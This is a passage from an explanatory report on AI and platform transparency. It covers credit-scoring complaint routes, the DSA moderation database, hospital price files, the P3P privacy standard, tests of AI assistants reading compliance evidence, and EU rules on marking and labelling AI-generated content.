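| The bank used wrong information about her | The bank, under the GDPR | Normally an answer within a month |
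| She wants a person to reconsider an automated credit assessment | The bank, under consumer credit law | A human review of the assessment and decision |
| The bank mishandled her data or ignored her request | The data protection authority | News of her complaint within three months, or she can go to court |
| The system breaks the AI Act | The market surveillance authority | The authority must take her complaint into account, but need not resolve her case |

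The bank can extend the one-month deadline by two months for complex requests, but it must tell her within the first month. Consumer credit law is usually the best route for someone who wants the loan, because it covers the decision itself. A complaint under the AI Act might help future applicants more than it helps her.

She also needs enough information to contest the decision. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes online hiring tests in which the employer receives more detailed results than the candidate, and warns that a candidate who cannot see those details can hardly defend herself. Likewise, publishing a credit-scoring model's average accuracy does not help an applicant whose score was low because the bank had recorded somebody else's debt as hers.

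### Checks an outsider can run

A journalist or debt adviser can test a published record in an afternoon, not counting the wait for a reply. The four verdicts from the German audit work well for this if the tester records the evidence for each one.

1. **Look for the entry.** Search the register and the company's website for the company, the product and the type of decision. Start from the home page, as an applicant would, and note how long it takes. If nothing turns up, ask the company in writing whether it uses such a system and, if it claims an exemption, which one. Until it answers, the verdict is "No Access", unless a law clearly requires an entry.
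2. **Check whether it is complete.** List the fields that the scheme requires and mark each as useful, vague, empty with a reason, or empty without one. For a credit-scoring model, look for the failed tests, the number of people in each group, who checked the results, and a contact for disputes. Do not combine the marks into one score, because a missing contact matters more than a missing logo.
3. **Check the dates.** The entry should show when the company last changed it, which version of the system it describes and when the tests ran. Compare them with the results file if it is public. Save a copy, and look for older ones in a web archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. If a failed age check has disappeared since the last copy, ask what changed.
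4. **Ask a question and make a complaint.** Use the published contact to ask something specific, such as "Have you tested this version for differences by age?" If the entry contains a real error, report it separately. Note when a person replies, whether the reply answers the question and whether the company corrects the entry. An automatic acknowledgement is not an answer.

Two people should run the last check from different addresses, since a company may treat a known journalist better than an unknown applicant. If neither has a proper answer after a month, they can send the dated correspondence to the regulator and record how long the regulator takes to reply.

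## Relying on researchers, journalists and software to read for the public

Few people who are refused a loan will spend an afternoon testing a register entry, and they may not need to if researchers, journalists or software read the records for them. The human-readable layer that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues call for would then matter much less.

The public can rely on intermediaries only if they can open the records without asking permission, download them in bulk, tell records apart by a stable identifier and look up what each field means. They also need money, a motive and independent information to compare the records with. The credit-scoring bundle fails the first condition, because the software saves it in a folder on the developer's computer. Older schemes for content moderation, hospital prices and website privacy met more of these conditions.

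### Billions of moderation decisions in one database

When an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to send the user a statement of reasons that is "clear and easily comprehensible". Article 24(5) requires it to also send a machine-readable copy, without personal data, to a public database.

Part of a structured statement could look like this, using values from the European Commission's *API and Schema*:

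```json
"decision_ground": "DECISION_GROUND_INCOMPATIBLE_CONTENT",
"category": "STATEMENT_CATEGORY_OTHER_VIOLATION_TC",
"content_type": ["CONTENT_TYPE_OTHER"],
"automated_decision": "AUTOMATED_DECISION_FULLY"
```

In plain language, software alone decided that something broke one of the platform's rules. The platform must also name the rule and explain the decision in free text. But *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites earlier research that found these explanations were often formulaic and machine-generated.

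In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Software had made 43 percent of the decisions they described without human involvement.

Access is good for a public register. The European Commission documents every field, gives each statement a unique identifier and a permanent link, and offers daily files for download. The Commission's *Explore Data Overview* rates the technical skill required as low for the dashboard, medium for the downloads, and high for the research interface and the software package.

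The main obstacle is the archive's size, which Maynard, who built his own tool to query it, puts at around four terabytes. The website's search is easier to use, but according to slides from FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, it covers only the last six months and returns at most 10,000 results. The Commission also offers lighter files, but according to its download page, they omit the longest text fields, where platforms explain their decisions. Someone with an ordinary laptop may therefore be able to see how decisions were categorised but not why platforms made them.

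Many people have used the database anyway. *Trading nuance for scale* analysed 439 million statements from its first four months and concluded that researchers and civil society could use it despite its flaws. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, examined 3.52 billion statements from 20 months and judged that the database fell short of its objectives. ITIF, a US think tank, also drew on the data in its report *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025).

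### Vague categories and a changed schema

*Automated Transparency* (2024), by Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues, studied 131 million statements from November 2023. More than 99.8 percent cited the platform's own terms and conditions instead of a law.

The ground for a decision and its category are separate fields, so a platform can cite its own terms as the ground and still choose "Violence" as the category. Ranucci and colleagues sometimes treat the 99.8 percent as the share of statements in a catch-all category, but that share is a different number and probably much smaller.

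The most common category is nevertheless the catch-all, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci and colleagues argue that this is partly because of the schema. The catch-all's keywords include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with other categories. Since anything a platform prohibits also breaches its terms, a platform can accurately put any violation in the catch-all.

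The Commission revised the schema on 1 July 2025 to match a new template for the platforms' transparency reports, in which they publish totals for each period. It added categories such as cyber violence, but it renamed "Scope of platform service" as the current catch-all and dropped "Pornography or sexualized content". A researcher who tracks vague reporting over time could therefore mistake the schema revision for a change in the platforms' behaviour.

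The revision did not fix other known problems. The field for specifying more precisely what a user did wrong is still optional, although researchers had asked the Commission to make more fields mandatory. The list of content types still has no option for an account, so Facebook and Instagram file most of their statements under "other". A platform can't give a precise answer if the schema has no option for it, and the same will be true of any schema for AI evidence.

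### Two sets of figures for the same decisions

Matching categories did allow one new check, because people could now compare the reports with the database at scale, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci made this comparison for eight platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), using all 630 million statements the platforms submitted in the second half of 2025.

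The table shows how often some platforms acted on their own initiative against content that broke their terms. The two columns should roughly match.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
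| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

YouTube listed about 176 times as many actions in its report as in the database. Different labels explain part of Snapchat's gap, since it recorded 1.76 million actions under user notices in the database but only 2,961 in its report. Labels cannot explain most of the gap, because Snapchat submitted only 2.45 million statements of any kind.

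X had the strangest entries. It labelled nearly all of its 218,000 statements as concerning synthetic media, and reported that almost every decision involved no automation and took effect on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. They gave X's database entries 1 out of 5 for quality and its transparency report 4.67, and suspect that separate teams produce the two.

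Software could have caught some of these errors before publication. For example, YouTube entered the web address of a PDF in the template's field for its number of users. Trujillo and colleagues recommend validating every report automatically, which would have caught that entry but not a false number in the right format.

The researchers could show that the two sets of figures conflict, but not which set is right, because the database leaves out the posts themselves. They also could not tell whether a platform was right to remove a particular post. According to Zornetta (2026), calls for independent checks assume that transparency reports can guide policy only if somebody can reliably verify them.

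Finding a problem has not been enough to fix it either. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an earlier audit by Trujillo and two colleagues, reported serious inconsistencies in X's statements. The later audit found that many of the old problems remained.

### What the affected user knows

The readable statements have had more direct results. *DSA : Strengthening Platform Moderation* (Szczepanski, 2026) cites Commission figures that platforms have reversed nearly 50 million decisions since 2024 after users appealed. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, which have reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*.

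These numbers do not prove that the notices were well written, since users could also complain about a bad notice. But a user who receives a notice knows what she posted, which researchers cannot learn from the database. Researchers can use the database to find patterns across millions of decisions that a single user cannot see.

In credit scoring, too, applicants and researchers know different things. An applicant can see that the bank has recorded somebody else's debt as hers, while a researcher with figures from two hundred lenders can find that one of them refuses far more women than the others. Neither could find the other's problem, so even with good intermediaries, the applicant would still need a document she can read.

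### Hospital prices for patients and for software

Since 2021 most US hospitals have had to publish their prices in two forms. One is a machine-readable file of charges for every item and service, including the prices negotiated with each insurer. The other is either a consumer-friendly list of prices for at least 300 services that patients can schedule in advance, or an online tool that estimates those prices. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, enforces both requirements.

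Hospitals have found the file harder to get right than the display. In a 2024 audit of 100 hospitals, the inspector general of the US health department found that 34 broke the rules for the file and 14 broke those for the display. The inspector general estimated that 46 percent of hospitals nationwide failed at least one requirement.

Compliance has since improved, though slowly. *Hospital price transparency is improving* (Dalli, 2026) reports that nearly half of 2,000 hospitals reviewed complied fully. A patient advocacy group says the number of compliant hospitals is a record and credits tougher enforcement by CMS, according to *More than half of hospitals still not fully compliant with price transparency* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). Advocacy groups have an interest in finding violations, but a hospital can rebut a false accusation by pointing to its file.

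#### Who reads the prices

Patients rarely look up hospital prices. In a 2021 survey by KFF, a health policy research organisation, only 9 percent of adults knew that hospitals had to publish their prices. About 14 percent said that they or a family member had looked online for the price of a hospital treatment in the previous six months.

A small group of professionals reads the machine-readable files. Turquoise Health, which sells products based on the files, combines thousands of separate downloads into one dataset. *First Look at New Hospital Price Transparency Provisions*, by Claxton, Cotter and colleagues, examined prices for KFF in October 2026 using Turquoise's data instead of files the researchers had collected themselves. Members of the public who relied on that analysis were therefore also relying on Turquoise.

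Hospital price data has commercial value because insurers, employers and hospitals all want to know what their competitors pay or charge. Companies could have a similar commercial reason to read AI evidence if, for example, banks wanted to compare scoring models before buying one. They have less reason to read evidence that matters mainly to people with little money, such as evidence on whether a welfare agency's software wrongly flags claimants.

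#### Effects on prices

Older projects suggest that published prices can lower costs a little if someone makes them easy to use. New Hampshire runs a website that estimates the price of medical procedures from insurers' payment records. The economist Zach Brown found in 2019 that the website reduced the cost of medical imaging by about 5 percent for patients and 4 percent for insurers.

Sunita Desai and colleagues (2016) found weaker results when two large employers gave staff an online price tool. Only 10 percent of the staff used it in the first year, and spending on outpatient care did not fall. Neither study tested the federal rule, but together they suggest that a readable tool helps only if people use it, and that most won't.

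#### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

Some hospitals used to enter 999999999 as an estimated price because CMS had told them to use that number when they had too few past payments to calculate an estimate. A schema that requires a number would accept it, and a program that didn't recognize the code would report that the treatment costs nearly a billion dollars. In 2025 CMS told hospitals to stop using the code and to give a dollar amount wherever they could calculate one.

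A final rule followed in November 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and CMS has enforced it since 1 April. Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Hospital Price Transparency* lists the main additions to the file:

- the median payment the hospital has actually received, with the 10th and 90th percentiles;
- the number of payments behind those figures;
- the hospital's national identification number;
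- a senior official's confirmation that the information is accurate and complete.

A median based on only three payments means little, as does a disparate impact ratio based on only a few people. Readers can now see the number of payments behind each median. The identification number lets software match hospitals reliably. CMS also requires the name of the official who vouches for the file, whereas the open item for the failed age check in the credit-scoring bundle includes no name.

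Claxton and colleagues found the new instructions clearer but still could not compare prices easily. Hospitals use the same field for final prices and for base prices that they adjust later. An analyst may have to read a free-text note to tell which is which. A person can do that for twenty prices, but it is hard to do systematically for millions, so a field name that seems obvious can mislead software more than people.

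Regulators have also widened their efforts. *CMS finalizes price transparency overhaul for payers* (Emerson, 2026) reports that a rule for insurers, released on 5 October, requires executives to vouch for their data and cuts "ghost rates", which are listed prices for services a provider does not perform. A day later, *FTC escalates price transparency crackdown with warning letters to hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had warned two dozen hospital systems that incomplete or misleading prices could break consumer protection law.

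The hospital files improved because outside readers complained about them and regulators could punish hospitals. The improvement has taken more than five years so far, and prices are easier to standardise than fairness tests.

### Privacy codes that browsers read for people

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was designed to spare people from reading privacy policies. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published it in 2002. A website would describe its privacy practices in code, and the browser would compare them with the user's preferences.

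Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser, relied on a short version called a compact policy, a string of three- or four-letter codes that a site sent with its cookies. By default, the browser blocked some cookies from advertisers and other third parties if the policy was missing or unsatisfactory. Millions of people therefore had software reading compliance claims for them without having to do anything.

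In 2010 Pedro Leon, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and checked them automatically for invalid codes and contradictions. They found errors on 11,176 sites, about a third, including 21 of the 100 most visited. Some errors were typing mistakes, but thousands of sites used identical invalid policies that people had recommended online as a way to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies.

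The trick worked because browsers following the standard ignored codes they did not recognise, so that later versions of the standard could add new ones. A policy full of nonsense codes therefore contained nothing that would make the browser block cookies. Under the default settings, 98 percent of the invalid policies left the site's cookies unblocked.

Google's compact policy included the English sentence "This is not a P3P policy!" Anyone who read it would have understood, but Internet Explorer found no codes it recognised, so it accepted the cookies. Microsoft complained publicly in 2012, and Google replied that P3P was impractical and that many other sites did the same.

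Nobody stopped it, partly because hardly anyone could see it. Users saw a working website, and site owners had a reason to leave the code alone. Outside certification didn't help much, since 134 of the sites with errors carried a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified websites. Leon and colleagues warned that people could not rely on the codes unless regulators acted against companies that posted false ones, but regulators took no action.

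The FTC did fine Google $22.5 million in 2012 for tracking users of a different browser, Apple's Safari. Google had told Safari users in plain English that the browser's default settings would block its advertising cookie. The cases also differ because Google was already under an FTC order about its privacy promises. But a false sentence is easier to explain to a judge than a meaningless string of codes, which is one reason to provide a readable version even if few people read it.

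Microsoft eventually removed P3P from its browsers, and the World Wide Web Consortium declared the standard obsolete in 2018.

Developers of software that reads AI evidence can avoid P3P's worst mistake by treating an unknown or missing value as a failure. Venturalítica's software has a related flaw: when it lacks the data to check a control, it skips the control without reporting that it did so. A dashboard for applicants or inspectors should show such a control in red, or at least in grey.

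### AI assistants as readers

An applicant could now give an evidence bundle to an AI assistant and ask what it means for her. Some publishers already expect this. FedRAMP's *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) offered the programme's security rules as text files "for use with AI agents", alongside a website and the structured data.

An assistant has advantages over the other intermediaries. It costs little to use, it can answer her particular question, and it can examine credit scoring without a commercial or political reason to do so. One with web access might repeat the audit of the gender ratio, since the German Credit data and its corrected documentation are public. Like a journalist, it could not do this with a bank's private records.

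#### How accurate they are

Ranucci and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on a task that resembles compliance checking. The model classified passages from the terms and conditions of 31 online services by the DSA categories they covered. One of the researchers then labelled 75 passages without seeing the model's answers.

The model's precision was 0.298 and its recall 0.425, which implies that 17 of its 57 labels matched the researcher's and that it missed 23 of the researcher's 40. Its accuracy was 94 percent, because most categories do not apply to most passages and each one the model correctly leaves out counts as a correct answer. A company could truthfully advertise that figure, and few customers would guess that most of the model's labels did not match the researcher's.

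The test has clear limits. The researcher had no legal training and worked alone, so some of the disagreements may be her mistakes. Others may come from overlapping categories. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models.

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues used much newer models in November 2026. Their AI reviewer matched the experts on the correctness and completeness of 37 draft requirements, where the majority of experts rejected none, but it did worse on clarity. The experts found only two requirements unclear, each about 300 words or longer, and the reviewer approved both. It agreed with the experts on the clarity of 31 requirements, while a program that approved everything would have agreed on 35.

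The same model was inconsistent between tasks. As part of the tool, it had rejected three groups of requirements. When the researchers gave it nine requirements from those groups under the experts' instructions, it rated them all highly for correctness and completeness, as the experts did. Neither verdict is necessarily wrong, because the tool has a different task, which is to check all of an article's requirements together. But an applicant who asked a question in two ways might get two verdicts and have no way to choose between them.

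The experts in that study compared each requirement with the passages it cited, but nobody checked whether the tool had left out any duties, so omissions could not lower the score. People who read an AI summary instead of the document don't check for omissions either.

Tests on other kinds of documents point to similar problems. Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that commercial AI tools for legal research gave false or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent of questions. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared thousands of AI summaries of scientific texts with summaries by people and found that the AI summaries were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralise. Both studies used older models, so current error rates are probably lower, but the same kinds of error are still worth checking for.

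#### Errors a lay user cannot detect

| Error | Example for the credit-scoring model | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | "The model is 92 percent accurate" | Searching the file for the figure |
| Omission | A summary without the failed age check | Reading all five results |
| Lost condition | "The bank must explain every refusal" | The wording of Article 86 |
| Misread label | Calling the "positive" rate an approval rate | The dataset's documentation |
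| Accurate report of a false entry | "The software passed its gender check" | Recalculating the ratio from the data |

An applicant can catch an invented figure if the assistant has to quote the source line for every figure it gives. The tool that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tested automates this check by keeping a fact about a system only if software finds the supporting quotation in the documents. A majority of the experts judged each of the 15 facts it proposed to be correct.

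Quotations do not help with the other errors. An applicant cannot search for a failed check she has never heard of. For the gender check, a quotation would make matters worse, because the file does record a "pass" and the quotation would show her that the assistant had read it correctly. A second assistant would probably give the same answer, since it would be reading the same file.

#### Testing the assistants before publication

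The bank can reduce these errors by testing popular assistants before it publishes. It could reuse the seven questions and answer key from the comprehension test. Because answers vary, each assistant would answer every question ten times with only the machine-readable files and ten times with the public statement as well. Five assistants would produce 700 answers, which staff could mark in a few days.

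Assistants given only the files will probably fail to answer the questions about responsibility and complaints, because the files don't include a bank's name or a phone number. The provider could add fields for both. If the assistants answer correctly once they have the statement, the bank should link to it from the files, so that software that finds the files also finds the statement.

The question about women and men is the most useful. The right answer is that the company doesn't know, but the results file records a pass. If most assistants reply that the software treats women and men equally, the provider should correct the file before anyone else relies on it.

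## Marking AI-generated content for software and for viewers

Article 50 of the EU AI Act may require a realistic AI-generated video to carry both a mark that software can read and a label that viewers can see. The two duties fall on different companies, and a video can lawfully reach its viewers with only the mark.

### What Article 50 requires

Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated.

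Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations using an AI system, to tell people when what they see or hear is a deepfake, meaning realistic AI-made content that would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under Article 50(5), the disclosure must be "clear and distinguishable" and reach people no later than their first exposure to the content.

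Deployers cannot rely on the provider's mark because people cannot perceive it without special tools, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission nevertheless applies Article 50(5) to the invisible mark by treating the detector's result as the information that has to be clear. "First exposure" then means the moment when a person opens the detector to check the content. This reading reconciles the two rules, but viewers who suspect nothing will never open the detector.

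The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments gave providers of generators already on the market by then until 2 December to meet the marking duty, but gave deployers no extra time. Nobody has to label deepfakes made before August.

In every case in this table, the generator's provider must mark the file. Whether anyone must also inform viewers depends on who made the video and why.

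| Who publishes a realistic AI video | Who must inform viewers under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| An advertising agency that made it for a client | The agency |
| An influencer who regularly earns money from posts | The influencer |
| A film studio, in an obviously fictional film | The studio, in a way that does not spoil the film |
| A private person posting for fun | Nobody |
| A platform showing someone else's video | Not the platform |

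A private person is exempt even if the video is a deepfake on social media. The European Commission does not count platforms as deployers when they only distribute other people's content, though it strongly encourages them to preserve marks and help people detect AI content. Viewers will not see a machine-readable mark on such a video unless someone chooses to display it.

Article 50 can also apply to compliance documents. The Commission excludes source code and several kinds of JSON file from the marking duty, so an evidence bundle would probably need no mark even if AI wrote it. A bank's AI-written statement about its credit scoring could need a label, because it informs the public about a financial matter. The bank could avoid the label by having a competent person review the text and by publishing contact details for whoever is responsible for it. The review would probably help applicants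 more than the label would.

### From the generator to the viewer

If someone generates a video of a politician giving a speech and posts it on a social network, the mark identifying it as AI-generated has to survive several steps before a viewer learns that the speech is fake.

The generator first attaches signed metadata. The main standard is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. People often call its records content credentials. A simplified record could include these lines:

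```json
"action": "c2pa.created",
"digitalSourceType": "trainedAlgorithmicMedia"
```

The record marks the file as made by a generative AI model. It also contains a hash of the content and the generator company's signature, which would reveal later changes but cannot stop people from removing the record. Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that metadata can be lost when people copy, reformat or re-upload a file. A screenshot is a new file, so it normally has none of the original's metadata.

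Many generators add a watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that people do not notice but a detector can find. A watermark can survive a screenshot, although heavy editing may destroy it. Detecting it also requires the right detector, so a platform that can read one company's watermark may miss another's. Companies can reduce this problem by sharing a technique. According to the law firm Bristows, OpenAI combines C2PA metadata with SynthID, a watermark developed by its competitor Google DeepMind, and offers a public tool for checking content.

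The platform must then look for the mark when the video arrives. It may support only one format, or strip the metadata before reading it. If it finds a mark, it still has to decide whether to show a label, how to word it and where to put it. The Commission does not consider information clear if it is under layers of menus, but that standard binds providers and deployers, so a platform that only distributes the video can put the label anywhere under Article 50.

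Text is harder to mark than video because plain text cannot carry metadata. Text watermarks slightly change how a model chooses its words, and they are reliable only when the text is long enough. A short AI-written post may therefore have no mark.

### The code of practice

The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but does not prescribe a technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, supplies the detail. Independent experts wrote the code, and signing it is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged it adequate, so signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are good enough, for instance by comparing them with the code.

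No single marking technique meets the legal standard, so providers who sign the code must normally use at least two, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). The usual pair is signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only one technique, and text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) does not need a watermark. IPTC (2026), which maintains metadata standards for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata, although the code does not name C2PA.

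Signatories also agree to keep existing marks, where feasible, when their systems transform a file, and to forbid users from removing them. The first commitment is more useful, because terms of service are unlikely to deter someone spreading a fake speech.

The code requires a detection tool that is in principle free. IPTC points out that fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each company's detector in turn. Signatories must make their detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. One option is a readable signpost in the file that identifies the right detector.

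The law firm Paul, Weiss considers that the detection requirement goes beyond the express marking duty in Article 50(2). The Commission disagrees. It reads the word "detectable" as requiring a means of detection, and says the code adds no obligations to the Act. The Commission's reading seems better, because a mark that outsiders cannot detect would not help them. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a company that has not signed the code could still argue the point in court.

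The code requires deployers to use labels that people can recognise without clicking anything. Where possible, the label should be part of the content itself, and audio needs a spoken disclaimer. The EU offers three optional icons: one for fully AI-generated content, one for AI-modified content, and a basic one that opens further details. Signatories must also correct mislabelled content after a substantiated report, according to the law firm Philip Lee.

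A label inside the picture is the best protection against a platform's mistakes because it survives re-uploading and screenshots and doesn't require the platform to read any metadata. However, anyone may be able to remove it by cropping the picture.

The European Commission (2026) lists 266 signatories to the code as of 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers include Lufthansa, the energy company Iberdrola and the National Bank of Romania. The image generator Midjourney was not on the list, but this does not mean it breaks the law.

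The code has no section for platforms. Meta, which owns Instagram, and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, signed only as providers, so their signatures cover what their generators produce but not what their social networks display. TikTok and Pinterest were on neither list.

### Enforcement

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50, except that the AI Office supervises many of the best-known generators. Authorities can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower of the two applies.

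*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, lists new bans that start on 2 December 2026, the same day as the marking duty for older generators. The bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, whether or not the output is labelled.

Complaints will probably work better against advertisers than against anonymous accounts. An authority can easily find out who paid for an advertisement, but it may struggle to show whether an unlabelled deepfake came from a political consultant, who had to label it, or a hobbyist, who did not have to.

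### How often platforms showed a label

The best evidence on whether marks reach viewers comes from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. In its first audit, from October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33 percent.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. All five platforms had promised to label synthetic content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, but the results were still inconsistent.

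The breakdown by generator gives some idea of where marks get lost. According to IPTC, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, so those files contained marks that a platform could read. However, Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta AI marked its images with an IPTC metadata field, a published standard that any platform could have supported. The images were machine-readable on all four platforms, but only Instagram's users learned that AI had made them.

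This gap may shrink, because Meta has signed the code and will have to use digitally signed metadata. If IPTC is right that only C2PA qualifies, Meta's images should carry the same kind of record as OpenAI's, although the other platforms would still have to choose to read it.

Both audits took place before Article 50 applied, so they cannot show whether the law has helped. They also used a tester's own posts, not a random sample of what people see in their feeds. The March audit used tools from three large companies that were already working on marking. Platforms would probably do worse with content from an open-source model whose user had switched the marking off.

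Detectors have had problems too. On 12 August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and had fooled five of the six. Companies whose generators were already on the market had until December to provide a means of detection, so the missing detectors were not necessarily violations.

### How viewers interpret labels

Viewers can see a label and still misunderstand it. In 2023 Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked roughly 5,000 people in five countries which content various terms described. People tended to apply "AI generated" to anything made with AI, whether or not it was misleading, and "deepfake" or "manipulated" to misleading content. The wording of the EU's "AI-generated" icon therefore suits its purpose, which is to disclose how the content was made, not whether it is true.

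Labelling content as AI-generated can make viewers doubt its accuracy. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants apparently assumed that AI had written the whole headline without supervision. A charity that labels an AI illustration of a real famine could therefore lose some of its readers' trust.

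Labels also don't fully stop a deepfake from influencing viewers. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed participants a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Most of those specifically warned that the video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. The three experiments were small, with 175 to 275 participants each, but they suggest that disclosure cannot undo all the harm to the person in the video.

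#### What people conclude from a missing label

Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) tested image labels on more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Labels made false claims with AI-generated images less believable, as intended, but they did the same to true claims. Labelling also made false claims more believable when they came with unlabelled, human-made images. Participants seem to have taken the missing label as a sign that the claim was true.

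Earlier research on fact-checking found a similar effect. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) put warnings on some false headlines in an experiment with 5,271 people. Participants rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than a control group did. In a second experiment on what people would share, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

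On a platform that labels as small a share of AI-generated posts as the platforms in the first audit did, a missing label is weak evidence that a post isn't AI-generated. Suppose 20 of every 100 posts in a feed are AI-generated, and the platform labels a third of those and nothing else. About 93 posts then have no label, and about 13 of them are AI-generated. An unlabelled post therefore has a 14 percent chance of being AI-generated, compared with 20 percent for any post in the feed. If the platform labelled 95 percent of AI-generated posts, the chance would fall to about 1 percent.

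Platforms could reduce the confusion by distinguishing content they have checked from content they have not. C2PA can also record that a camera took a picture, so a platform could put a positive label on authenticated photographs, much as Pennycook and colleagues did for true headlines. Article 50 does not require this record, and it would prove only where the picture came from, since people can stage a scene or photograph a screen.

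### Making platforms show the mark

The EU's Digital Services Act partly fills the gap in Article 50. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as disinformation during elections, and it lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video among the measures for doing so. But the European Commission describes these markings as a possible measure, and a platform could argue that it has reduced the risk in other ways.

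Since September 2025, China has required platforms to check uploaded files for AI metadata and add a visible notice when they find it. Platforms must also label content as suspected AI if they find other signs of generation. California's AB 853, passed in 2025, requires large platforms, from 1 January 2027, to detect standard provenance data and let users see it.

Under such duties, platforms will display wrong marks along with correct ones. In 2024 photographers complained that Meta had put "Made with AI" on real photographs after minor edits with AI tools, and Meta changed the label to "AI info". When Meta signed the EU code, it warned that a growing variety of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to the marketing publication PPC Land. Meta has an interest in lighter rules, but its concern is reasonable given how many cookie banners people already click through.

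A narrow EU duty could avoid most of this. Platforms would have to keep any valid signed mark that arrives with a file and show one standard label whenever the mark identifies the content as fully AI-generated. They would not have to guess about unmarked files, and a photo would get no label if the photographer had used an AI tool to remove a speck of dust. People could still evade the rule by posting a screenshot. But the rule would cover the hobbyist's deepfake speech if the file arrived with its metadata intact, and nobody would have to work out whether the hobbyist was a deployer.
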